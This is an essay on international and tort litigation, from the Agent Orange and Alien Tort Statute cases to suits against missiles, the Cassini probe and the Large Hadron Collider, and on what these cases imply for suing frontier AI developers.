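In March 2005, Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled for the plaintiffs on most preliminary questions in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*. He held that companies could be liable under the Alien Tort Statute, that the statute covered aiding and abetting, and that the case did not raise a political question. He also rejected the argument that the companies had only done what the government required. He wrote that a manufacturer told to break international law could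 refuse, even if it had to abandon its business.

Weinstein nevertheless dismissed the case because he found no settled rule that prohibited herbicides in war. JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses Agent Orange lawsuit* (2005) reported that he also found the plaintiffs had not proved that Agent Orange caused their illnesses.

On 22 February 2008, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Vietnam Association for Victims of Agent Orange/Dioxin v. Dow Chemical Co*. Their opinion goes through the treaty rules the plaintiffs had relied on.

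| Treaty | Relevant rule | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations of 1907, Article 23(a) | Bans "poison or poisoned weapons" | The treaty does not define poison, and states disagreed about defoliants with unintended toxic effects. |
| Hague Regulations of 1907, Article 23(e) | Bans weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" | The judges read the rule as requiring intent, and thought it too vague. |
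| Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Bans poisonous gases and similar liquids in war | The United States did not join until 1975, and states had attached too many reservations for the treaty to count as custom during the war. |
| Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 | Makes it a grave breach to cause great suffering wilfully | The plaintiffs had not alleged that the government meant to harm people. |

Both sides tried to use a 1945 US Army legal opinion by Major General Myron Cramer. Cramer concluded that an army could lawfully destroy enemy crops with chemicals, provided that the chemicals did not poison enemy personnel through contact or food. He called their toxicity a question of fact. The plaintiffs argued that dioxin failed his condition. The judges stressed his distinction between attacking people and attacking plants, and did not examine whether the herbicides met the condition.

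The judges gave more weight to the American government's position over the years. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Kennedy in 1961 that defoliants broke no rule of international law. In 1969 the United States voted against a UN resolution that would have interpreted the Geneva Protocol as covering them. When President Ford gave up the first use of herbicides in war in 1975, he described this as national policy and said the protocol did not require it. The plaintiffs conceded that authorities on the law before 1975 went "both ways", which left them little chance of proving the settled rule that *Sosa* required.

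The plaintiffs had also cited the convictions of the Zyklon B suppliers. The judges said those cases were different because Tesch, one of the suppliers, had known his gas would be used to kill people, while the military had bought Agent Orange to kill plants.

The court's reasoning on intent is open to criticism. It acknowledged that the ban on poison was "categorical", and the text of that ban does not mention intent. The word "calculated" in the rule on unnecessary suffering comes from an English translation. The official French text uses *propres à causer*, meaning "likely to cause", and the first Additional Protocol of 1977 uses similar language. The court's finding that states disagreed about herbicides is much stronger and was enough to defeat the claim.

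The appeal judges also refused to order a clean-up. The companies said it would cover 5.5 million acres, and the court had no authority over land in Vietnam. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2009, according to *Thirty Years of Agent Orange Litigation* (Majkowski and Aiosa, 2010), a history by two defence lawyers.

Someone suing over a dangerous AI model would face the same problem with intent, because a developer can usually say that any harm was a side effect of a product meant for something else.

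### The government contractor defence

The Vietnamese plaintiffs had also made ordinary tort claims, including negligence and product liability, which did not depend on international law. Those claims failed because of the government contractor defence.

The Supreme Court had established this defence in 1988, after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot drowned. His father blamed the manufacturer for an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The justices reasoned that if contractors had to pay for design choices that the military had approved, judges would be second-guessing those choices and the government would end up paying more for its equipment. A contractor therefore escapes liability under state law on three conditions:

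- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The product met them.
- The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Agent Orange easily met the condition about specifications. Military researchers had identified the herbicidal properties of its ingredients in the 1940s, and the government later set the formula. It also prescribed the coloured band on the drums, which gave the mixture its name. In 1967 the government used the Defense Production Act to make the companies speed up deliveries, which took up essentially all their capacity.

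American veterans began suing many of the same companies in 1979 and settled in 1984 for $180 million, with no admission of fault, according to Ng's *The 84-Year-Old Fight Against Chemical Giants*. Other veterans sued later, and the Second Circuit ruled against them on the same day it dismissed the Vietnamese case, in a decision published by Leagle. The judges found no evidence that the companies had withheld knowledge of a danger grave enough to affect the military's decisions. They then applied the same defence to the Vietnamese plaintiffs' tort claims.

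The defence would give little protection to a frontier developer that designs a general-purpose model itself and sells it to the public, because no government has specified the design. A developer that builds a model to an army's detailed requirements would have a much better case, but it would still have to tell the army about any hazards it had found in its own tests that the army did not know about.

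### Tran To Nga's case in France

Tran To Nga worked as a war correspondent in the forests of southern Vietnam and remembers an oily mist falling from aircraft. She later developed diabetes, cancer and blood disorders, and her first daughter died of a heart defect at 17 months. She became a French citizen, which allowed her to sue foreign companies in a French court over harm suffered abroad. In 2014 she brought a civil claim against 14 chemical companies at Évry, near Paris.

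The plaintiff sued the herbicide manufacturers under ordinary tort law, so she did not need to find a treaty that bound them. The manufacturers themselves invoked international law, arguing that a state's immunity for its sovereign acts also protected them because they had produced the herbicides on the US government's orders.

The court at Évry agreed in May 2021 that it had no jurisdiction, because the companies had acted on the orders of a government engaged in a "sovereign act", according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam association for AO victims issues statement on Tran To Nga's lawsuit*. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 22 August 2024.

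She then appealed to the Court of Cassation, where the public prosecutor recommended annulling the Paris ruling, according to VietnamPlus' *AO lawsuit sees encouraging signal ahead of French top court hearing*. The prosecutor's legal opinion is independent and does not bind the judges. VietnamPlus' *French Court of Cassation considers reopening Agent Orange lawsuit* reported that the main issue at the hearing on 16 June 2026 was whether the companies had been doing business or exercising the sovereign power of the United States.

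On 8 July, France's Court of Cassation decided that Tran's Agent Orange lawsuit raised a question of principle and referred it to its plenary assembly, the court's most authoritative panel (Tuổi Trẻ, *Tòa Phá án Pháp chuyển vụ kiện chất độc da cam*, 2026). If she wins there, the case will probably return to the Paris appeal court before different judges (Viet Nam News, *French Court of Cassation considers reopening Agent Orange lawsuit*, 2026). She would still have to prove that the companies were responsible for her illnesses.

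The companies' immunity argument seems weak for contracts they accepted voluntarily, since selling goods to a government is normally commerce. It is stronger for deliveries that the government compelled from 1967. The plenary assembly's decision could matter to AI companies with military customers, because a broad immunity would protect them in France even if French law otherwise allowed a claim against them.

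### Kiobel, Jesner and Nestlé

Meanwhile, the US Supreme Court was narrowing the Alien Tort Statute. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused oil companies of helping Nigeria's armed forces attack villages. The justices presumed that the statute, like other American laws, did not apply to conduct abroad, partly because applying it there might lead judges to interfere in foreign policy. A company's mere presence in the United States did not overcome that presumption. The number of new suits fell sharply afterwards.

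*Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) removed foreign companies as defendants. Victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories said that a Jordanian bank had moved money for terrorists, partly through its New York branch. Jordan objected to the suit. The justices held 5–4 that Congress should decide whether to accept the diplomatic risks of suits against foreign companies.

In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six men from Mali said that traffickers had forced them to work on Ivorian cocoa farms as children. They sued Nestlé's American subsidiary and Cargill, which bought cocoa from such farms and gave farmers money and training. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had made the important decisions in the United States. The Supreme Court held that general business decisions, which nearly every company makes at its headquarters, could not turn a claim about Ivorian farms into a domestic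 one.

Five justices in *Nestlé* indicated that American companies had no special immunity under the Alien Tort Statute. A plaintiff might therefore still be able to sue an American company if its employees had done the harmful work in the United States.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, members of the spiritual movement Falun Gong and relatives of members who had disappeared sued Cisco Systems, a maker of networking equipment based in San Jose, California. China had banned Falun Gong in 1999. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had customised its products for repression, which the company has denied. No court ever tested their allegations, which the judges had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

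According to the complaint, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find Falun Gong members, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco campaigned for the work. It allegedly advertised its technology in brochures at Chinese trade fairs as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and described the movement's members as "viruses" in internal files. China chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts.

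The plaintiffs said Cisco's engineers in California then designed a system that could recognise Falun Gong members from patterns in their internet use and monitor them in real time. It also held their addresses and information about their finances and families. Officials allegedly used the family information to threaten detainees during torture sessions meant to make them renounce their beliefs. Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition.

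A trial judge dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in 2023. It held that both the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act covered aiding and abetting. The holding on the second statute mattered to one plaintiff's claim against two Cisco executives. When the Supreme Court heard the case in April 2026, several justices seemed to prefer judging such claims on their individual facts, according to Law360's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Doe I, et al* (2026). The June decision went much further than those remarks had suggested.

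The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new causes of action for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, started from *Sosa*'s holding that the statute only grants jurisdiction. She argued that Congress should decide who may sue, especially in this area, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to define and punish offences against the law of nations.

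*Sosa* had nonetheless left judges some room to create new rights to sue. Barrett thought later rulings on other kinds of lawsuit had taken it away. Under those rulings, judges must not create a right to sue if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might hesitate. Suits under the Alien Tort Statute always involve foreign policy, she wrote, and that is such a reason. Even a claim against an American company usually requires a court to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities. Congress had also provided its own remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act, which was another reason for judges not to create one.

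In *Sosa*, the Supreme Court had predicted that a few new claims would pass its test. Barrett called that group a "null set" and noted that the Court had never created such a claim. If the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the main violations, they also had no right to sue over aiding and abetting them. The justices therefore did not have to decide what Cisco knew about the persecution, or whether an accomplice must share the torturer's purpose.

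The justices split differently on the Torture Victim Protection Act, with eight agreeing that it does not cover aiding and abetting. The act makes an individual liable if he "subjects" someone to torture, and Barrett reasoned that a person who helps from a distance does not do that. She also relied on *Central Bank of Denver*, a 1994 securities case in which the Court refused to read aiding and abetting into a statute that did not mention it. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but objected to any rule that Congress must use particular "magic words".

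Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on that act. She thought someone who supplies the tools for a torture chamber subjects the victims to torture. Justices Kagan and Jackson joined her dissent on the Alien Tort Statute, where she accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it.

Her main objection was that Congress had not written Blackstone's three offences into the statute either. If judges could hear those claims, she saw no reason to exclude others that were equally well established. She cited official opinions from the 1790s, including one by Thomas Jefferson, that treated the statute as covering the abduction of slaves from Spanish and French territory. Those abductions did not involve ambassadors, safe conducts or piracy.

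Barrett answered that judges in 1789 believed they were discovering such claims in existing law, whereas modern judges would be creating them. She left the claims for Blackstone's three offenses in place in case anyone had relied on them.

Sotomayor also disputed the foreign-policy argument. The United States had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and China had not objected to this suit, although it had objected to an earlier one. Some governments had asked American courts to hear cases about abuses in their countries. She also argued that suits under the statute were few, citing a study that counted only 300 by 2022, 52 of them successful.

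Sotomayor is right about what happened to *Sosa*. The majority kept that case's holding about jurisdiction but discarded its test for new claims. *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, also describes the decision as overruling *Sosa*. Sotomayor's argument about foreign policy is also stronger in this case. But Barrett's claim was about who should weigh the diplomatic risks, and showing that one suit would have done little diplomatic harm does not rebut it.

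### Which claims survive

After *Cisco*, the following claims remain possible:

- **Under the Alien Tort Statute**, a foreigner can still sue over the violation of a safe conduct, an offence against an ambassador, or piracy. The majority declined to reconsider those claims. It did not settle whether someone who merely helped a pirate would be liable.
- **Under the Torture Victim Protection Act**, a victim can sue a person who carried out or ordered torture or an unlawful killing with a foreign government's authority. Cisco and the US government also accepted that commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes.
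- **Under other statutes**, people can sue where Congress has expressly said so. For example, Americans injured by certain terrorist organisations can sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack, and victims of forced labour can sue businesses that knowingly profited from it.
- **Under state law**, claims such as negligence and product liability are unaffected, and the current suits against AI companies rely on them.

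A self-executing treaty would presumably also be enough if its text overcame the presumption, noted in *Medellín*, that treaties do not let private people sue.

The *Cisco* decision may also undo an earlier verdict. CACI, an American contractor, supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and former detainees won a judgment against it for conspiring in their abuse. In July 2026 CACI (2026) asked a federal appeals court to throw out the judgment, arguing that *Cisco* had removed the court's jurisdiction over the claims. The argument is clearly strong because the detainees had relied on torture and cruel treatment, which are not among Blackstone's three offences.

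In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) argues that the decision makes it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity in abuses abroad. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

### Why general-purpose technology was already a difficult target

Even before June 2026, a company that sold the same product to everyone had good defences. The plaintiffs against Cisco sued over a system they said it had designed for one customer, not over its ordinary routers. They said Cisco designed the system knowing which people that customer wanted to find and what would happen to them.

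*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how much harder it is to sue over a service open to the public. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. It alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. Congress had expressly allowed suits for aiding terrorism, so the family did not need judges to create a cause of action.

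In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, who had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the attack. The Court held that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in a wrongful act so as to help it succeed. It found that the platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user, and that the family had not connected them closely enough to the attack.

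Some federal courts made suits under the Alien Tort Statute even harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to show that the company shared the abuser's purpose. In 2015 the Second Circuit dismissed a claim that IBM had helped South Africa's apartheid government by designing technology for identity documents, because the plaintiffs had not shown that IBM acted in order to strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. The Ninth Circuit required only knowledge, which is one reason the case against Cisco lasted as long as it did.

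A frontier developer selling one model to millions of customers is more like Twitter than like Cisco as the complaint describes it. But an AI model tailors its help to each user, which a social network does not, so a plaintiff could argue that *Taamneh* protects AI companies less. That argument is reasonable when the model gives detailed instructions for an attack, but the plaintiff must still show that the company itself culpably took part in the attack, not just that its software helped.

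Many AI disasters would have fallen outside the Alien Tort Statute anyway, because victims also had to name a rule of international law that someone had broken. Under *Sosa*, that rule had to be clear and almost universally accepted, and states have not agreed on one that forbids releasing a dangerous model.

### What Congress would have to enact

Congress can reopen this route, since the majority's main objection was to judges creating a right to sue. It could amend the Torture Victim Protection Act or pass a new statute. To let foreign victims sue a company such as Cisco, the law would need to:

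1. Give victims an express right to sue, because jurisdiction alone is no longer enough.
2. Cover companies, by using a word such as "person" instead of "individual".
3. Include aiding and abetting, and say whether the helper must know about the abuse or intend it.
4. State whether it applies to conduct abroad and to foreign companies, so that judges do not rely on the presumption in *Kiobel*.

These changes would help people whom a government had tortured with a company's assistance, but they would not by themselves stop a developer from releasing a model that might help a private criminal. To prevent that, Congress would have to make releasing an unsafe model a civil wrong and let claimants seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. Congress could do so under its power to regulate commerce, and claimants would not need to prove a violation of international law.

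## National courts asked to stop missiles, a space probe and a particle collider, 1983 to 2012

Between 1983 and 2012, people in several countries asked courts to stop nuclear missiles, a plutonium-powered space probe and a particle collider before they hurt anyone. The courts refused every request. Some judges thought the decision belonged to governments, while others thought the feared disaster was too speculative. The second reason would be more useful to a frontier AI developer than the first.

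### Pershing II missiles in West Germany

In December 1979 the NATO allies agreed to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Pershing II ballistic missiles would go to West Germany, and low-flying cruise missiles would go to several countries, including Britain. Deployment began in November 1983.

A group of Germans asked their Federal Constitutional Court for an emergency order. They said the government had violated their constitutional right to life, because accepting the missiles made a Soviet nuclear attack more likely. International law was more useful to them than to most litigants, because Germany's constitution makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above ordinary statutes.

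On 16 December 1983, the German judges refused to stop the missiles. The complainants failed on causation because any attack would be the Soviet government's decision, for which the German state was not responsible. They also failed on justiciability, because the judges had no legal standard for predicting how the Soviet government would react and left that assessment to the German government and parliament.

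A year later the Green party's members of parliament lost a different challenge in the same court. They argued that the government had needed a new statute, since an American president would decide whether to fire the missiles. The judges held that parliament had already given enough authority when it approved the NATO treaties, and they did not settle how dangerous the missiles were.

### Greenham Common

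The United States planned to put 96 cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base 60 miles west of London where women had set up a protest camp. On 9 November 1983 some of these women, joined by an American living in London and two members of Congress, sued President Reagan in New York over the plan.

The British women relied on the Alien Tort Statute. They claimed that the deployment broke five customary rules: the ban on the threat or use of force, a right to survival, the laws of war, and the bans on crimes against peace and on genocide. The missiles began to arrive five days after they sued, and the judge twice refused a temporary order.

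In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984), the government's main argument was that the Constitution leaves foreign policy to the President. Judge David Edelstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York began by rejecting it, reasoning that the plaintiffs had asked him whether the deployment was legal, not whether it was wise, and that courts decide questions of legality.

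The judge dismissed the case anyway because he had no workable way to establish the facts. To hold that the deployment broke any of the five rules, he would have had to find that it was aggressive and made nuclear war likely. The plaintiffs said the missiles would let the United States start a limited nuclear war and would tempt the Soviet Union to strike first, while the government said they would deter an attack and push Moscow to negotiate. The White House, the intelligence services and foreign governments held the evidence, much of it secret. An injunction would also have changed NATO policy.

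The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985). It found no fault with Edelstein's reasoning but thought it "even clearer" that the Constitution commits such questions to the political branches.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap the missiles. Nobody can show what would have happened without the deployment, so it is still unclear whether its supporters were right, although they can cite the treaty in their favor. A judge in 1984, without the benefit of hindsight, had little chance of settling the question.

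American judges were willing to review some decisions about nuclear missiles. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and a judge can check whether an agency has done so without having to predict a war. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Lamm v. Weinberger* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Air Force had to obey this law when it chose among the options Congress had left open for basing the MX missile. The court found no exception for national defence and no political question that barred review.

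### Cruise missile tests in Canada

In July 1983 the Canadian government agreed to let the United States test cruise missiles over Canada. Operation Dismantle, a coalition of peace groups, asked the courts for an injunction and a declaration that the decision was unconstitutional. It relied on section 7 of the year-old Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects "life, liberty and security of the person".

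Operation Dismantle argued that satellites cannot easily spot cruise missiles, so once countries had deployed them nobody could verify an arms control treaty. It said this would speed up the arms race, make nuclear war more likely and make Canada more of a target. The trial judge let the case go ahead, but an appeal court stopped it.

The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the claim on 9 May 1985. *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (Young, 2010) explains that the government had argued that national security decisions lay outside the Charter and that courts could not judge them. All six judges disagreed. They had "no doubt" that the Charter bound the cabinet, even in foreign policy, as Double Aspect's *Operation Dismantle at the Olympics* (2012) also notes.

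Five of the six judges nevertheless found the link between the tests and any harm "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical" to support a claim. Chief Justice Dickson said the tests might just as easily make war less likely. A court normally assumes at this early stage that the plaintiff's facts are true, but Dickson did not apply that rule to guesses about how foreign governments would behave.

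Justice Wilson thought the court should not prejudge whether the plaintiffs could prove their case. She still voted against them, because she did not think section 7 forbade the steps governments constantly take that put citizens at some risk in order to protect the community, such as going to war.

The factual problem was almost identical in the two cases. The Greenham women lost mainly because Edelstein held that judges could not answer the question, while Operation Dismantle lost because Dickson found the plaintiffs' case on causation too speculative. Dickson's reasoning is a greater obstacle to someone suing a private company, because it does not depend on the defendant being a government. Wilson's would be less of an obstacle, since a company does not have a state's duty to protect the community from its enemies.

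### Protesters who pleaded international law

Other opponents of military policy broke the law and raised international law as a defence. A defendant does not have to show standing, because the prosecutor brings the case.

In June 1999 three women boarded a floating laboratory for Britain's Trident nuclear submarines on Loch Goil, in Scotland, and threw computers and other equipment into the water. At their trial they argued that Trident was illegal, relying partly on the World Court's 1996 opinion, and the judge told the jury to acquit them.

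Scotland's chief prosecutor, the Lord Advocate, could not undo the acquittals, but he could ask a higher court to state the law for future cases. In *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2000*, decided in March 2001, the High Court of Justiciary gave four answers, all against the protesters:

1. The content of international law is a question for the judge, so neither side may call witnesses to prove it.
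2. No customary rule entitles a private person to damage property because she objects to Britain's nuclear weapons.
3. A sincere belief that the law justifies the damage is not a defence.
4. Scots law has no general defence of preventing someone else's crime.

The judges also thought the protesters had misread the 1996 opinion. Its humanitarian rules govern armed conflict, and in the judges' view a country that keeps armed submarines at sea in peacetime as a general deterrent is not making the kind of threat that international law prohibits.

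In English law, a 1967 statute provides a defence for people who use reasonable force to prevent a crime. In March 2003 several people broke into or tried to enter RAF Fairford, from which American B-52 bombers were about to attack Iraq, and some of them damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers. They were protesting against a conventional war rather than nuclear weapons, and said they were trying to prevent the crime of aggression, which means waging an unlawful war.

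The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the defendants in *R v Jones* in 2006. The judges agreed that aggression is a crime under customary international law, but held that "crime" in the statute means a crime under English law, and that only Parliament can create new crimes. If aggression were automatically a crime under English law, a criminal court would have to decide whether the government had gone to war lawfully.

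The same rulings would apply to someone who wrecked a data centre to stop the release of an AI model. *Jones* also matters to claimants who stay within the law, because it shows that customary international law does not automatically become part of English law, a limit that later hurt Al-Haq's case.

### The Cassini space probe

In October 1997 NASA was preparing to launch Cassini, a probe to Saturn. Sunlight there is too weak for the solar panels of the time, so Cassini drew its electricity from about 33 kilograms of plutonium. Opponents feared that the rocket would explode on launch, or that the probe would burn up in the atmosphere when it swung past Earth in 1999 to pick up speed. NASA put the chance of an accident during the flyby at less than one in a million.

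The Green Party of Hawaii County and others asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop the launch of NASA's Cassini probe under the National Environmental Policy Act. NASA had published an environmental study in 1995 and a supplement in 1997, so the plaintiffs had to argue that these were inadequate. Judge David Ezra refused a temporary order, and Cassini took off on 15 October 1997.

The probe passed Earth safely and orbited Saturn until 2017. This is only weak evidence for NASA's estimate, since the probe would probably have passed safely even if the risk had been one in a hundred. But NASA had some experience on which to base the estimate. Rockets had failed before, an American satellite carrying plutonium had burned up in 1964, and engineers could crash and heat the plutonium's containers to see whether they broke. The next plaintiffs to sue in Honolulu over a scientific project feared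 something that had never happened.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the border between France and Switzerland. It collides beams of particles at almost the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. It belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, whose members in 2008 were 20 European countries.

Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, had already tried to stop a smaller collider on Long Island in 1999 and 2000, according to The Harvard Crimson. On 21 March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped to pay for the new machine. They had no lawyer. They described three ways in which the collisions might destroy the Earth:

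- The collisions might create a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.
- They might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet.
- They might create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii first rejected the plaintiffs' international argument. They had cited the European Council's text on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm, and the European Commission's "Science and Society Action Plan". Gillmor ruled at the hearing that neither document bound the United States, because no treaty or other measure had made them part of American law.

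She was right, because both were policy documents of an organisation to which the United States does not belong. The plaintiffs would have had a better argument if they had claimed that precaution was a rule of customary law, although states disagree about whether it is.

That left the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies only to "major Federal actions". Gillmor first considered the federal funding. The United States had contributed $531 million towards the collider, less than 10 per cent of its construction cost, which the government put at $5.84 billion. Earlier courts had found shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 per cent too small, and she would not count money the agencies had budgeted but not yet spent.

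She then considered how much control the United States had over the collider. It was a non-voting observer at CERN's council and had no say over how CERN built or ran the machine. American laboratories had helped with 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. The plaintiffs disputed this account at the hearing but gave her no written evidence. On 26 September 2008 she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

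Gillmor acknowledged that the "extremely complex debate" concerned more people than physicists, but wrote that Congress had not passed the environmental statute to have federal judges settle it. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* points out that the statute prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones, so the plaintiffs could at best have won a delay while officials wrote a report. The same commentary credits the publicity around the plaintiffs' warnings with pushing CERN to produce a more thorough safety report.

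Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, notes that Gillmor decided only that a federal court lacked jurisdiction on the grounds put to her, and did not say that an American state court would have lacked it.

On 24 August 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in a five-paragraph ruling. Zyga (2010) reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that the judges found Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm". He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm does not give a person standing. The judges also found that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the government's failure to write an environmental report, since CERN ran the collider.

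The judges' ruling on control is convincing, but their ruling on harm is weaker because they did not say what evidence would have made the threat credible. They wrote only five paragraphs, too few to discuss the physics.

### The European suits

A German citizen named Schröter sued CERN in Zurich in 2008, but the court dismissed the case because a treaty with Switzerland gives CERN immunity (Johnson, 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). CERN has a similar treaty with France, its other host country. Both treaties require CERN to offer another way of settling disputes, such as arbitration, but nobody seems to have used this option.

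Schröter then sued the German government, asking it to use its position as a CERN member to stop the collider from operating at full power. This claim concerned a state's duty to regulate, and the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take it up in February 2010. The judges accepted that a state must protect life and that this duty can extend to the risks of research. But they required a claimant to explain coherently how the harm would occur and to address contrary scientific findings. General distrust of physics was not enough, and the size of the feared disaster did not lower the requirement. The judges reasoned that otherwise an objector could block any research project by predicting a sufficiently terrible disaster from it.

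Lower courts then rejected the main claim. In the last ruling, in October 2012, an administrative appeal court in Münster held that the government could rely on CERN's safety reports.

Another group applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in August 2008. Only states can be defendants there, so the group sued Austria, another CERN member. Johnson reports that the court refused an emergency order in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. The applicants could still pursue the case, according to a press report quoted in a reader's comment on Cuniberti's article, but the refusal left CERN free to start the collider.

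### How a judge might weigh the end of the world

No court heard evidence on whether the collider was safe. The American law professor Eric Johnson tried to work out how one could. He did not expect a disaster and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine, but he thought courts should be able to decide.

Johnson began by asking whether a judge can forbid something merely because it is careless. American judges rarely do, since carelessness is not normally a civil wrong until it injures someone. His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), in which a railway wanted to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge thought it very unlikely that a landslide would hit a passing train. The appeal court overruled him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble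 with human life, at whatever odds".

American judges screen scientific experts by asking whether a theory is testable, has been peer reviewed and is generally accepted among scientists. Johnson argues that these tests fail for the collider, because an experiment that proved the critics right would destroy the Earth, and because general acceptance proves little if the scientists' careers depend on the machine.

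Cost-benefit analysis doesn't resolve the problem either. Judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the loss of the Earth is treated as infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite even when the probability is one in a trillion. CERN's physicists had said that there was no risk "of any significance", which could mean a probability of zero or a very small one.

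Putting a finite price on human extinction does not help much. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, valued it at $600 trillion and calculated that the Long Island collider had a net cost of $100 million. Johnson slightly changed two of Posner's guesses and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson then valued every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable and got a loss of about $3.9 septillion, a 25-digit number. At that price, even a one-in-a-trillion risk would have an expected cost of nearly $4 trillion. Yet under the traditional rules of American tort law, a wrongdoer owes no damages for an instant death that leaves no relatives behind.

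Johnson concluded that the judge should stop trying to check the physics and ask how likely the physicists were to be wrong. He proposed four lines of inquiry:

1. Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
2. How likely are mistakes in the calculations, data or assumptions?
3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have led honest people astray?
4. Do the people vouching for safety stand to gain from the project?

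For the second of these he drew on work by the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert who gives the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The full calculation is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so lowering the expert's estimate would hardly change the total.

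Johnson found plenty to ask about. The case for the collider's safety had changed twice in ten years:

| Year | Argument that black holes were no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Accelerators were far too weak to make them. | In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider could make them if space has extra dimensions. |
| 2003 | They would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN stopped resting its case on it. |
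| 2008 | They would grow too slowly to matter, or would already have destroyed certain dense stars. | An astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, disputed this, and CERN stood by it. |

Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore based their argument on the survival of white dwarfs, which are dense enough to trap both kinds. They relied on eight of these stars and cited a single paper for five of them. Mangano worked for CERN, and Giddings was about to become a visitor there.

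Johnson's strongest evidence is perhaps an earlier mistake. Before the Long Island collider opened, four physicists, three of whom planned to run experiments on it, assessed the risk that it would destroy the Earth. They reported that, on one set of assumptions, the chance was below one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. They withdrew the remark after another physicist, Adrian Kent, challenged their reasoning.

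### Objections to Johnson's method

Physicists could reply that peer-reviewed studies had found no significant risk, as *A Lawyer's View of the Risk of Black Hole Catastrophe at the LHC* (2010) notes at the start of its account of Johnson's work. A CERN employee's conflict of interest was a reason to check the safety argument, but it did not make the argument false or weaken the evidence from the eight white dwarfs.

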